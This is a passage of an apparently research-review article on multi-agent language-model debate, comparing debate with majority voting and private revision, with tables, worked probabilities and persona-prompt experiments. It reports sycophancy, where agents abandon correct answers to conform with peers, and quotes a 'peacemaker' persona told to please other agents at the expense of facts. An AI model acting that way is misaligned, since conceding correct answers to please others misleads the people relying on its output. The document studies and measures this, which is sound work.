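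But the NAR and the sycophancy score partly record the same event. GPT-5-mini is instructed to look for signs that an agent changed its response to match the others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one has, by definition, changed its response to match. The agents also had to keep their explanations within 100 words, which left little room to show any independent reasoning they had done.

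A useful check would be whether the sycophancy score correlates just as strongly with how often agents replace *wrong* answers with right ones. If it does, the score mostly measures how readily agents switch. The scores were lowest in the first round and rose as the debate went on, so Yao and colleagues recommended stopping after two or three rounds.

### When the stronger models are in the majority

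*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tests whether debate leads astray only groups of weak models or also groups made up mostly of stronger ones. It uses GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed here from most to least accurate when answering alone. The researchers formed ten groups of three agents and compared each group's majority answer before the debate with the one after two rounds. Both answers come from a vote among the same agents, so any difference comes from the revision rounds and not from voting.

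The table shows five of the groups. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions. MMLU is an older, easier version of MMLU-Pro.

| Group (% correct before → after debate) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
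| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

In the first three rows, where stronger models outnumber a weaker one, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons. The two groups led by GPT-4o-mini lost at most 2.2 points, and any one of those losses could be due to chance. The group of two Llama agents and one Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points and ended up less accurate than a single Llama on all three tasks.

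Three Llama agents lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points when they debated one another. Replacing one of them with Mistral, a weaker model, roughly doubled that loss.

Debate did help some groups. In the group with one agent of each kind, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on mathematics. The two weaker models in that group could outvote GPT-4o-mini at the start, so accuracy presumably rose when GPT-4o-mini persuaded one of them. All ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA, but only seven did on MMLU and four on mathematics.

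Wynn and colleagues found that individual agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right in most settings. Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when neither peer shared it. This is consistent with conformity, though some of these switches may have been reasonable. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents depended on their peers in a similar way when solving logic problems. Agents that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time with every model tested, but the models differed clearly in how well they coped with a wrong majority.

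Wynn and colleagues also tried to counter sycophancy by telling the agents to maximise a payoff they would receive for each right answer. The agents still switched from right to wrong about as often as before, and in many cases more often. If they could tell that their peers were wrong and only needed a reason to say so, the payoff should have reduced these switches. The researchers concluded that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures, and that the models' abilities and the type of task also matter.

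It is also unclear how many of the changes the peers caused. *The Cost of Consensus* points out that neither Wynn and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues ran controls to separate the effect of the peers' messages from the effect of the debate prompt. Some of the changes would probably have happened anyway, since agents often change their answers when they reconsider alone.

Hao and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and question set. In all eight, models switched from wrong to right at least as often as from right to wrong, but only the largest sample, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, gave clear evidence that helpful switches were more common. The models they tested were generally more capable than those in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, which may partly explain why the two papers' results differ.

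A debate may lose little accuracy even when its agents often give in. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, three copies of Qwen3-4B debated their verdicts. When they disagreed at the start, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. Yet the debate's accuracy was 87.04%, only slightly below the 87.81% for one agent. The debate ended whenever all three agreed, so it could not overturn a correct verdict they shared. When Qwen3-4B debated with two weaker models instead, accuracy was 84.52%.

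### Counting collapses and corrections

To see whether giving in does more harm than good, we need to count the right answers that debate gains as well as those it loses. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts both for panels of three agents that all use the same model. The agents answer a multiple-choice question separately, then debate for three rounds. A collapse is a debate that starts with a correct majority and ends with a wrong one, and a correction is the reverse. If the majority is right both times, the answer is preserved, and if it is wrong both times, the error is unrepaired.

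They illustrate the method with 200 MMLU-Pro questions answered by a panel of GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening majority right | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Opening majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The panel was right on 152 questions before the debate (76%) and on 151 after it (75.5%). The debate changed whether the majority was right on 11 questions, with 5 corrections (wrong to right) and 6 collapses (right to wrong). Because these mostly cancelled out, the number of right answers fell by only one.

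The panel corrected 10.4% of its wrong majorities (5 of 48) and lost only 3.9% of its right ones (6 of 152). That was still a net loss of one correct majority, because the panel started with about three times as many right majorities as wrong ones. Reporting only the two rates would have made this debate look clearly beneficial.

This method is fairer than DCR to agents that never change their answers. A panel of three such agents would have no collapses and no corrections, which correctly shows that the debate made no difference. But their DCR would be 100%, even on questions where two right agents outvoted a wrong one.

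However, counting majorities misses some concessions. If only one of three agents starts with the right answer and then gives it up, the opening majority is often already wrong, and the debate then counts as unrepaired. Some of GLM-4.6's 43 unrepaired debates may have lost a right answer this way. When there was no majority, Li and colleagues broke the tie alphabetically. This rule decided about 10% of the majorities in the part of their data where they checked it.

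Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro with six models, a rate of 3.7%. The rate is higher among debates that had a correct majority to lose. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost 10.2% of its correct majorities, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each had one collapse in 200 debates. Of all the collapses, 149 began in the first round of debate, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

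These percentages can't be compared with the DCR of 86.36%. DCR covers only debates that begin with a disagreement, including those where only a minority of agents started with the right answer, and it counts every unresolved disagreement as a failure. Li and colleagues include debates in which all three agents started out right, and these seldom go wrong.

### Why direction matters more than frequency

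Li and colleagues compared how often models revised their answers during debate with the share of their correct majorities that collapsed. The last column gives the 95% interval.

| Model | Debates | Revision rate | Correct majorities that collapsed (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 0.705 | 2.15 | 0.59–7.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,003 | 0.726 | 8.46 | 6.91–10.34 |
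| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 500 | 0.512 | 11.19 | 8.50–14.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 498 | 0.458 | 2.35 | 1.19–4.56 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised about equally often, but Llama's correct majorities collapsed about four times as often. Li and colleagues use this pair as their main example, although Sonnet's figure comes from two collapses among 93 correct majorities, and the intervals for the two collapse rates overlap. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini are a more convincing pair. They also revised at similar rates, but Haiku's correct majorities collapsed almost five times as often as GPT-4o-mini's, and the intervals are far apart. Haiku also revised less often than Sonnet, but its correct majorities collapsed more often.

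These comparisons aren't exact because the models debated different selections of questions, but the same pattern appears when two models answer the same questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, debate among copies of Mistral Small 4 produced 20 collapses, where the majority went from right to wrong, and 21 corrections, where it went from wrong to right, for a net gain of one question. Llama 3.3 70B had fewer than half as many changes, with 6 collapses and 13 corrections, but a net gain of seven questions.

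The number of revisions limits how much a debate can change the score, and their direction determines whether the score goes up or down. Suppose two panels each start with the right majority answer on 60 of 100 questions, and in each panel debate turns 20 majorities from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The first panel corrects 15 wrong majorities and loses 5 right ones, so it ends at 70. The second corrects 5 and loses 15, so it ends at 50. Many revisions don't affect the score, because the agent moves from one wrong answer to another or the majority stays the same.

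The direction also depends on the task. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared how well a single reference model and a debating panel judged whether a source supported a text. When their labels differed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. Some of these differences may come from the choice of reference model, since changing it reversed several results.

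Across 14 models, Li and colleagues found that revision rates were only moderately correlated with collapse (rank correlation 0.47). The accuracy of the opening majority was more strongly correlated (−0.79), with panels that started out more accurate tending to lose a smaller share of their correct majorities. Capable models may also revise less. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) found that on mathematics problems, stronger models changed their answers less often when they first saw their peers' responses.

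Frequent revision can still be a useful warning that a particular debate will end with a wrong answer. *The Value of Variance* (2026) found that agents changed their answers more often and disagreed more in debates that ended that way. But those debates are also the most likely to involve hard questions, on which agents have the most errors to correct.

### What stopping the debate would cost

If frequent revision is a warning sign, one remedy would be to stop the agents from revising. Li and colleagues tested the simplest version of this by replaying 6,525 debates among four small open models. They "froze" every debate, keeping the opening majority answer and ignoring everything the agents said afterwards.

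Freezing every debate prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 right answers, or 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. The balance differed widely between models.

| Model | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 112 | 174 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 461 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 71 |
| Total | 251 | 804 |

Qwen3-4B accounts for more than half of the lost corrections. Without it, freezing would still have done more harm than good, but by a smaller margin, with 201 collapses prevented and 343 corrections lost. For Llama, the numbers of collapses and corrections are almost equal, so its debates achieved little overall.

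These totals give equal weight to losing a right answer and missing a correction, but a company might reasonably consider losing a right answer worse. Freezing all of these debates would be worthwhile only if each lost right answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as each missed correction (804/251).

Li and colleagues tried a more selective rule, which estimated each debate's risk of collapse from how easily the model had changed its answers in an earlier test. They tuned the rule on three of the models to maximise the net number of right answers, then applied it to the fourth. The tuned rule never froze a debate, because no version that froze any improved the results on the three models used for tuning.

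Another rule froze a debate whenever the majority changed in the first round. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, this prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, an apparent net gain. But all of the collapses came from four Qwen models in a reasoning mode, where the model writes out long working before it answers. Most of their responses stopped before stating a final answer, apparently because of a length limit, so the program had to guess the answer from the unfinished text.

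Li and colleagues ran those four models again with the reasoning mode turned off. The share of correct majorities that collapsed fell from 48% to 2.5% for one model, and from 22–41% to 2.4–6.5% for the other three. In these runs, the first-round rule prevented 16 collapses but lost 17 corrections.

Reasoning models still lose correct answers even when they have enough room to finish. In a follow-up with much higher length limits, Li and colleagues found both collapses and corrections in all eleven combinations of reasoning model and task they tested. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, at two levels of reasoning effort on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, this time treating ties as undecided. At low effort, 43 of 1,384 correct majorities ended up wrong or undecided, and 78 of 488 wrong ones were corrected. At medium effort, the figures were 33 of 1,491 and 49 of 402. More reasoning made the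 opening answers more accurate and reduced the number of collapses, but it also left fewer mistakes for the debate to fix.

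## Does debate beat asking one model several times?

Debate corrects some wrong answers but also changes some right ones to wrong ones, and in several experiments so far the two effects nearly cancel out. If debate can't beat a majority vote over independent answers, eliminating sycophancy may only restore the accuracy a panel had before its agents read one another's answers.

### What a vote gains and copying loses

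Suppose three agents independently answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time.

| Agents right at first | Probability | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.6³ = 21.6% | Right |
| Two | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% | Right |
| One | 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8% | Wrong |
| None | 0.4³ = 6.4% | Wrong |

With three agents, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68.3% with five agents and 75.3% with eleven. But if two of the three agents copy the third, chosen without regard to its reasons, the panel is right only when that agent is right, and accuracy returns to 60%.

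A debate can also do better than the vote. Let *r* be the share of the 28.8% of cases in which a lone right agent wins over the other two, and *l* the share of the 43.2% in which a lone wrong agent does. If unanimous panels don't change their answer, the panel's accuracy in percent is

64.8 + 28.8*r* − 43.2*l*

If agents copy a random agent, *r* and *l* are both one third and accuracy is 60%. If they never concede, both are zero and the result is the same as the vote. Debate beats the vote only if a lone right agent wins over its peers more than 1.5 times as often as a lone wrong one does. In this example, agents that stop copying indiscriminately recover 4.8 points. They can gain up to 28.8 more, but only if they can recognise a good argument from a minority.

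The arithmetic assumes that each agent has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly. If a model always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right, voting doesn't help, because its copies all get the same 40 wrong. On a question where each agent has only a 40% chance, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 35.2%.

### Five agents against their own first vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of debate's gain comes from majority voting. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers compared the majority answer before and after debate. The table shows four of their seven tasks, with two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses.

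| Task (% correct) | Qwen2.5 7B: one agent | Vote | Debate | Llama 3.1 8B: one agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

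With both Qwen and Llama, debate was more accurate on average than a single agent but less accurate than the vote. Longer debates did worse, and after five rounds average accuracy had fallen to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama. A version in which a central agent combined all the agents' responses was even less accurate, and with Qwen it did much worse than a single agent.

Debate beat the vote on some tasks, such as with Qwen on medicine and commonsense questions, though by less than three points. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy dropped from 99% to 76% with debate, and to 67% with a third round. If the agents had only copied one another at random, it should have dropped to about 81%, the level of a single agent, so the exchange seems to have drawn agents towards wrong answers in particular.

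With a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, voting helped much more on grade-school mathematics than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages. In mathematics, one agent scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3% and debate 94.0%. On HellaSwag, the scores were 86.2%, 86.7% and 86.3%. The copies presumably made much the same mistakes on HellaSwag, so voting could correct few of them.

Voting also works only when a program can count the answers, which rules out tasks such as summarising a news story. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on that task, the overlap between the best agent's summary and a reference summary hardly changed from round to round.

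### Why discussion can leave beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate, which works as follows.

1. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. Suppose the right answer has weight 6 and the wrong one has weight 4. The agent's belief in the right answer, *p*, is then 6/10.
2. The agent picks its answer at random in proportion to the weights, so it is right 60% of the time. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution based on the weights, then draws an answer from those probabilities.)
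3. After reading the round's answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it, including itself.

Call the total weight *S* and the number of agents *n*. If *c* agents gave the right answer, the new belief is

*p*′ = (*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*)

If the agents' beliefs average *p*, we should expect *np* of them to be right. Replacing *c* with *np* gives (*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*), which equals *p*, so the expected belief after the round is the same as before it.

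With three agents that start at 6 and 4, the new belief is 9/13, 8/13, 7/13 or 6/13, depending on whether three, two, one or none of them were right. Some debates strengthen the right answer and others weaken it, but the average, weighted by the probabilities in the first table, stays at exactly 0.6. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

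The theorem applies directly to each agent's belief, not to the vote. After a round, all three agents have read the same answers, so their beliefs have shifted together and their next answers are less independent. This makes voting less effective even when the average belief does not drift. In the example, a vote on the new answers is right 64.6% of the time, slightly less than the opening vote's 64.8%. If the starting weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so that peers count for much more, the figure is 62.6%.

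The conclusion depends on two assumptions that may not hold in real debates. One is that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as it is. Suppose one agent has better evidence and starts with weights of 9 and 1, while two others start at 6 and 4. After a round, the weaker agents' expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.623, but the stronger agent's falls from 0.9 to 0.854, and the group's average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such unequal groups. For the average to rise, the others must therefore give the better-informed agent extra weight, or that agent must hold its own view more firmly. If it had started with 90 and 10, its belief would have fallen only to 0.894, and the group's average would have risen to 0.713. The assumption is most likely to fail in tasks that give each agent different facts.

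The other assumption is that every answer counts the same, regardless of how good its argument is. Suppose right answers come with better reasoning and so add 2 to the weight, while wrong ones add 1. In the example with three equal agents, the expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.644 in one round. If wrong answers get the extra weight instead, because they are longer or more confident, it falls to 0.555.

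The theorem therefore mainly shows what follows if language models treat all answers alike. Whether they do is an empirical question. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But accuracy could also stay flat if the agents did respond to arguments and the persuasive wrong ones cancelled out the persuasive right ones.

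They also tested how much a bias towards the truth would help. In one version of the debate, the program locked each correct answer so that other agents could not talk the agent who gave it into changing it. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. Nobody could use this method in practice because it needs the answer key, but it shows how many right answers the group could reach if it could recognise them.

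Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both averaged about 76.3% accuracy, roughly three points better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from a majority vote on the opening answers.

More conformity thus improved the debates because the majority was usually more reliable than any one agent. In the three-agent example, an agent that always adopts the majority answer goes from 60% to 64.8% accuracy without understanding any of the arguments. This may be why Hao and colleagues saw individual GPT-4o agents improve after reading their peers' responses while the accuracy of the group's vote stayed the same.

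### When identical agents repeat one idea

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu describe debate with a different model, in which each response expresses an underlying idea, or "concept". This might be a way of reading the question or a method for solving it. An agent that reads its peers' responses infers which concept is most likely and answers accordingly. It weighs a concept *θ* by

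P(*θ*) × P(question | *θ*) × P(response 1 | *θ*) × … × P(response *n* | *θ*)

The agent would use the first two factors on its own. Each peer's response adds another factor, so the effect of a repeated idea compounds. Suppose an agent alone gives the right concept twice the probability of a wrong one, and each peer's response is three times as likely under the wrong concept. After one response, the odds of right to wrong are 2 to 3. After three, they are 2 to 27, and the agent gives the wrong concept a probability of about 93%.

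Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine the agent's answer, outweighing the other responses and the question. They also show that with identical models, the chance that a round of debate changes the most likely concept shrinks towards zero as more agents join. If agents share a misconception, perhaps from similar training data, the debate tends to settle on it, and expected accuracy falls as more of them share it.

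In this account, the agents update on evidence, not out of a desire to agree. But the multiplication counts every response as independent evidence, even when it comes from a copy that shares their mistakes.

To test how repetition affects a model's answer, the researchers prompted some of eleven agents to give a randomly chosen answer and the rest to give a different one. A model that read all eleven responses was more likely to repeat the chosen answer when more agents had given it. Showing the model only the five most dissimilar responses weakened this effect.

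Estornell and Liu then combined this filter with two other changes. One keeps the responses most relevant to the question, and the other has a model list the errors in each response and correct them. On high-school exam questions, one GPT-3.5 agent scored 73%, while six copies scored 74% after ordinary debate and 79% with the changes. The main results don't include a majority vote, so it is unclear how much of the gain a vote would have matched. The error-correction step also takes several extra calls to the model.

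In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, each agent's belief drifts at random around its starting point, while in Estornell and Liu's model, agents settle on the most common idea. Neither model gives much reason to expect debate among identical agents to beat a vote on their opening answers, even if none of them is sycophantic.

### Spending the same budget without discussion

Doubts about whether debate is worth the extra computation appeared soon after the first debate papers. Estornell and Liu cite *Are we going MAD?* (Smit, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark on medical questions, as evidence that debate can be unstable and do worse than a single model. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks. None consistently outperformed simpler single-agent methods, even when the debates used more computation.

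Debate uses many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, mainly because agents read each other's responses. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten agents each read nine peers' responses in two rounds of revision. With Qwen2.5 7B on hard arithmetic problems, a debate used 18,240 tokens per problem, of which 15,812 were input. One direct answer used 207. The tokens for one debate would be enough for 88 separate answers to vote on, although this comparison somewhat favors voting because input tokens usually cost less than output tokens. The paper's main results don't include such a vote.

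Debate did not lose accuracy when each Qwen agent read two randomly chosen peers instead of nine. It scored 59.7% using 8,251 tokens, compared with 58.8% for the full version. On hard exam questions, a single Qwen agent with more room to work through each problem scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. But the same single-agent approach scored only 43.5% on the arithmetic problems, so it is not a general substitute for a panel.

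### Revising alone or with peers

Private revision gives agents a second look at the question, unlike a vote on their opening answers. Each agent reconsiders alone, seeing only its own previous answer, and a program then takes the majority answer.

*The Cost of Consensus* compared private revision with debate, using ten copies of a model. Another condition gave agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect. The agents answered questions from GSM-Hard, which contains grade-school math problems with large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects from MMLU.

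| Task and model (% correct) | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Private revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

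Private revision beat debate in all six rows, at a third to a half of the cost, although both differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen did better with irrelevant reasoning than with its peers' work on the problem. Debate did the most damage to Ministral's arithmetic. Private revision succeeded where debate failed on 100 attempts, and in 56 of those, most of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

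*The Cost of Consensus* attributes much of this to sycophancy, but its measures can't show that. Its rate of "modal sycophancy", which reached 85.5% in these experiments, appears to count every agent whose answer matches its peers' most common one, including agents that held that answer from the start. In a later test with a reasoning model, the rate was above 93% even though no more than 6.1% of answers changed in any round.

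It also reports how often at least one agent had the right answer but the vote returned a wrong one. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, this happened on 13.7% of questions after debate, but on 21.0% after private revision, where no agent could have deferred to another. Ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time, so its presence is weak evidence that the group knew it.

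Li and colleagues reached the opposite result in a follow-up to their study of collapses and corrections. Panels of three either debated or revised their answers privately, starting from the same saved opening answers so that only the revisions differed. Debate produced more right answers than private revision in all eleven comparisons that used models in a reasoning mode, and in seven the gap was too large to attribute to chance. With gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, for example, debate finished with 50 more right answers on a set of 1,324 competition mathematics problems.

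Private revision also scored lower than debate in twelve comparisons without the reasoning mode, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. It led fewer correct panels to a wrong majority, but it also corrected fewer wrong panels and left more of them tied, which Li and colleagues count as wrong. When they instead gave each tie the expected score of a random choice among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points below debate to 0.4 above it. Much of debate's advantage in these comparisons therefore came from breaking ties.

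Breaking a tie well is still useful. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's panels rose from 1,155 right answers to 1,226 over the debate. Of the 71 extra right answers, only 13 came from correcting wrong majorities, after subtracting the right majorities lost, and the other 58 came from the 108 panels that began undecided. If three agents give three different answers, a random pick is right at most a third of the time, so the agents' reasoning seems to have led their peers to the right answer more often than chance would.

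### Why the two experiments disagree

Panel size probably explains part of the conflict. Three agents can easily give three different answers, which leaves a tie for debate to settle. Ten agents rarely tie, and *The Cost of Consensus* broke any ties by the agents' stated confidence.

The opening answers also differed. *The Cost of Consensus* told its agents to be concise and use at most four lines, so their first answers may have contained easy mistakes that a second look could fix. On GSM-Hard, private revision raised the accuracy of Ministral's vote from 27.7% to 48.3%. The reasoning models in Li and colleagues' study could write thousands of words before first answering. The differences Li and colleagues report imply that private revision left the vote's accuracy between about four points lower and three points higher.

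What the agents read may also matter. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a program cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens and put the most confident peer first, whereas Li and colleagues showed agents the panel's previous responses. A short extract may include a peer's conclusion without enough of the reasoning to check it.

Model capability may also matter, since *The Cost of Consensus* mostly used older models that don't reason at length. When it repeated the test with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, against 87% for private revision and 86% for the opening vote. On GSM-Hard, debate scored lowest, with 72.0% against 73.6% for private revision and 73.0% for the vote. Each test had only 100 questions, so these gaps may be due to chance. Size alone doesn't seem to help, because Qwen2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode, did better on GSM-Hard with private revision (63.0%)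 than with debate (58.6%).

Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Li and colleagues did test the prompt's wording by replacing the debate prompt with a neutral request to review one's own answer. Private revision still scored about 2.5 points below debate in the two models they tried, with ties again counted as wrong. They also note that they matched the number of calls but never gave a lone reasoning model the debate's full budget. Debate may therefore beat private revision for some reasoning models and still be a poor use of computation.

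### Mixing models

A panel of different models may make fewer shared mistakes, which should help a vote. But the panel often includes weaker models. If one agent is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, all independently, their majority is right only 74.4% of the time, which is worse than asking the best agent alone. A debate in such a panel has to move the weaker agents towards the stronger one more than it moves the stronger one towards them.

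In Estornell and Liu's experiments, mixed panels did worse than six copies of their better model in all twelve comparisons. Each mixed panel had three copies of one model and three of another, chosen from GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, and debated for ten rounds on four tasks. On arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88% and six of Mistral scored 19%, while a panel with three of each scored 56%.

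*The Cost of Consensus* reports both the best and the worst results for mixing models. On GSM-Hard, five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62% after debate, compared with 39.3% for ten Llama agents and 20.7% for ten Ministral agents. Before the debate, at least one agent in the mixed panel was right on only 54% of the problems, so the panel solved some that none of its members had solved at first. When the same panel revised its answers privately instead, it scored 50%. But on MMLU-Hard, the same mix scored 48%, compared with 62% for ten Ministral agents.

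A mixed panel of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, 25 points below ten Qwen agents, but the discussion can't have caused most of that gap. Before any discussion, at least one agent in the mixed panel was right on 19.3% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for ten Qwen agents and 45.3% for ten Llama agents. The mixed panel probably faced harder problems or different settings.

In small pilots by Li and colleagues, three mixed panels of newer models each debated the same 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The panel of Mistral Small 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 74% to 81% accuracy, a second panel gained three points, and a third gained nothing. Each panel's opening vote was tied on 20 to 28 questions, so the gains depend partly on how ties are broken. The researchers don't treat these pilots as evidence about which panels work best. The pilots also lack the most important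 comparison, which is with each panel's strongest member answering alone.

Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to create variety. Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents answer medical questions in roles such as doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer. Debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. On grade-school mathematics, where the roles included a lawyer and an economist, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

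### Sharing confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) that ordinary debate lacks two things that help human groups deliberate: diverse opening views and explicit statements of how confident each agent is. The confidence has to be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the weights model, calibrated confidence would let agents give more weight to the peers most likely to be right, so the average belief could rise.

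Asking models how confident they are may not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The agents in *The Cost of Consensus* rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw their peers' ratings. On GSM-Hard, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the opening ratings were exactly 100, depending on the model. Qwen's average rating was 99.1 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong. Debate made the ratings even less useful. On MMLU-Hard, the gap between Qwen's confidence in right and wrong answers was 4.2 points after private revision and 1.4 after debate.

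More varied opening answers didn't help much on their own either. With more random text generation, at least one of the ten Qwen agents began with the right answer on 80.3% of MMLU-Hard questions, up from 75.3%. Accuracy after debate rose only from 60.7% to 61.7%, which could easily be chance.

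## Does telling a model to disagree work?

If chat models give in too easily, the simplest remedy is to add a sentence to each agent's prompt telling it not to, which requires no retraining. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that prompts which made agents more stubborn led to better final answers. Such an instruction could change how an agent talks about its peers' answers, which answer it gives, or how often that answer is right.

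Researchers have mainly tried three kinds of instruction:

- A persona prompt describes a character that the agent keeps throughout the debate, such as an honest assistant who doesn't mind disagreeing.
- A tone instruction tells the agent how to treat the message it is about to answer, for example by looking for weaknesses in it.
- A devil's advocate instruction tells the agent which side to take, whatever its own answer is.

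None of these instructions gives the agent new information about the question. They might make it check its peers' reasoning more carefully, but they might also just make it less willing to change its answer.

Making an agent more stubborn in general has limited benefit, because an agent that never changes its answer is no more accurate than it was before the discussion. To improve on that, the prompt has to prevent changes from right to wrong more often than changes from wrong to right.

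### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao and colleagues wrote eight persona prompts, from a "troublemaker" at level 1 to a "peacemaker" at level 8. The level 1 prompt tells the agent to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing, and not to adjust its views just to please others. The level 5 prompt tells it to look for common ground while staying generally accurate. The level 8 prompt describes the agent as sycophantic and tells it to please the other agents, even at the expense of the facts.

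The level 1 prompt doesn't tell the model to object to answers it thinks are right, so the troublemaker is not a devil's advocate. The prompts at higher levels call for both more agreement and less accuracy. If peacemakers do badly, one reason may be that their prompt allows wrong answers.

The researchers tested every pairing of personas in two-agent debates, counting the ordinary prompt as a ninth option. There are 45 pairings for two copies of one model. There are 81 for Qwen3-32B with Llama 3.3 70B, because it matters which model gets which persona. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA.

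| Pair (% correct) | Ordinary prompt | Worst personas | Best personas | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 83.62 | 81.98 | 83.87 | 85.50 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 81.00 | 78.95 | 82.06 | 85.50 |

Two Qwen agents did worst when both were peacemakers. The worst combinations in the other groups also usually consisted of very agreeable agents, and these combinations had higher disagreement collapse rates.

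It is less clear which personas work best. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, arguing that a debate needs some tension but must remain steerable. A group of one Llama and two Qwen agents did do best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers, but a pair of one Qwen and one Llama agent did best when both were troublemakers.

Even with the best personas, both pairs scored below a single model. The best of the 81 persona combinations for Qwen and Llama scored 82.06%, whereas Qwen alone scored 85.50%. Personas made more difference on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for the same pair differed by 5.9 points.

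### The best of 81 attempts

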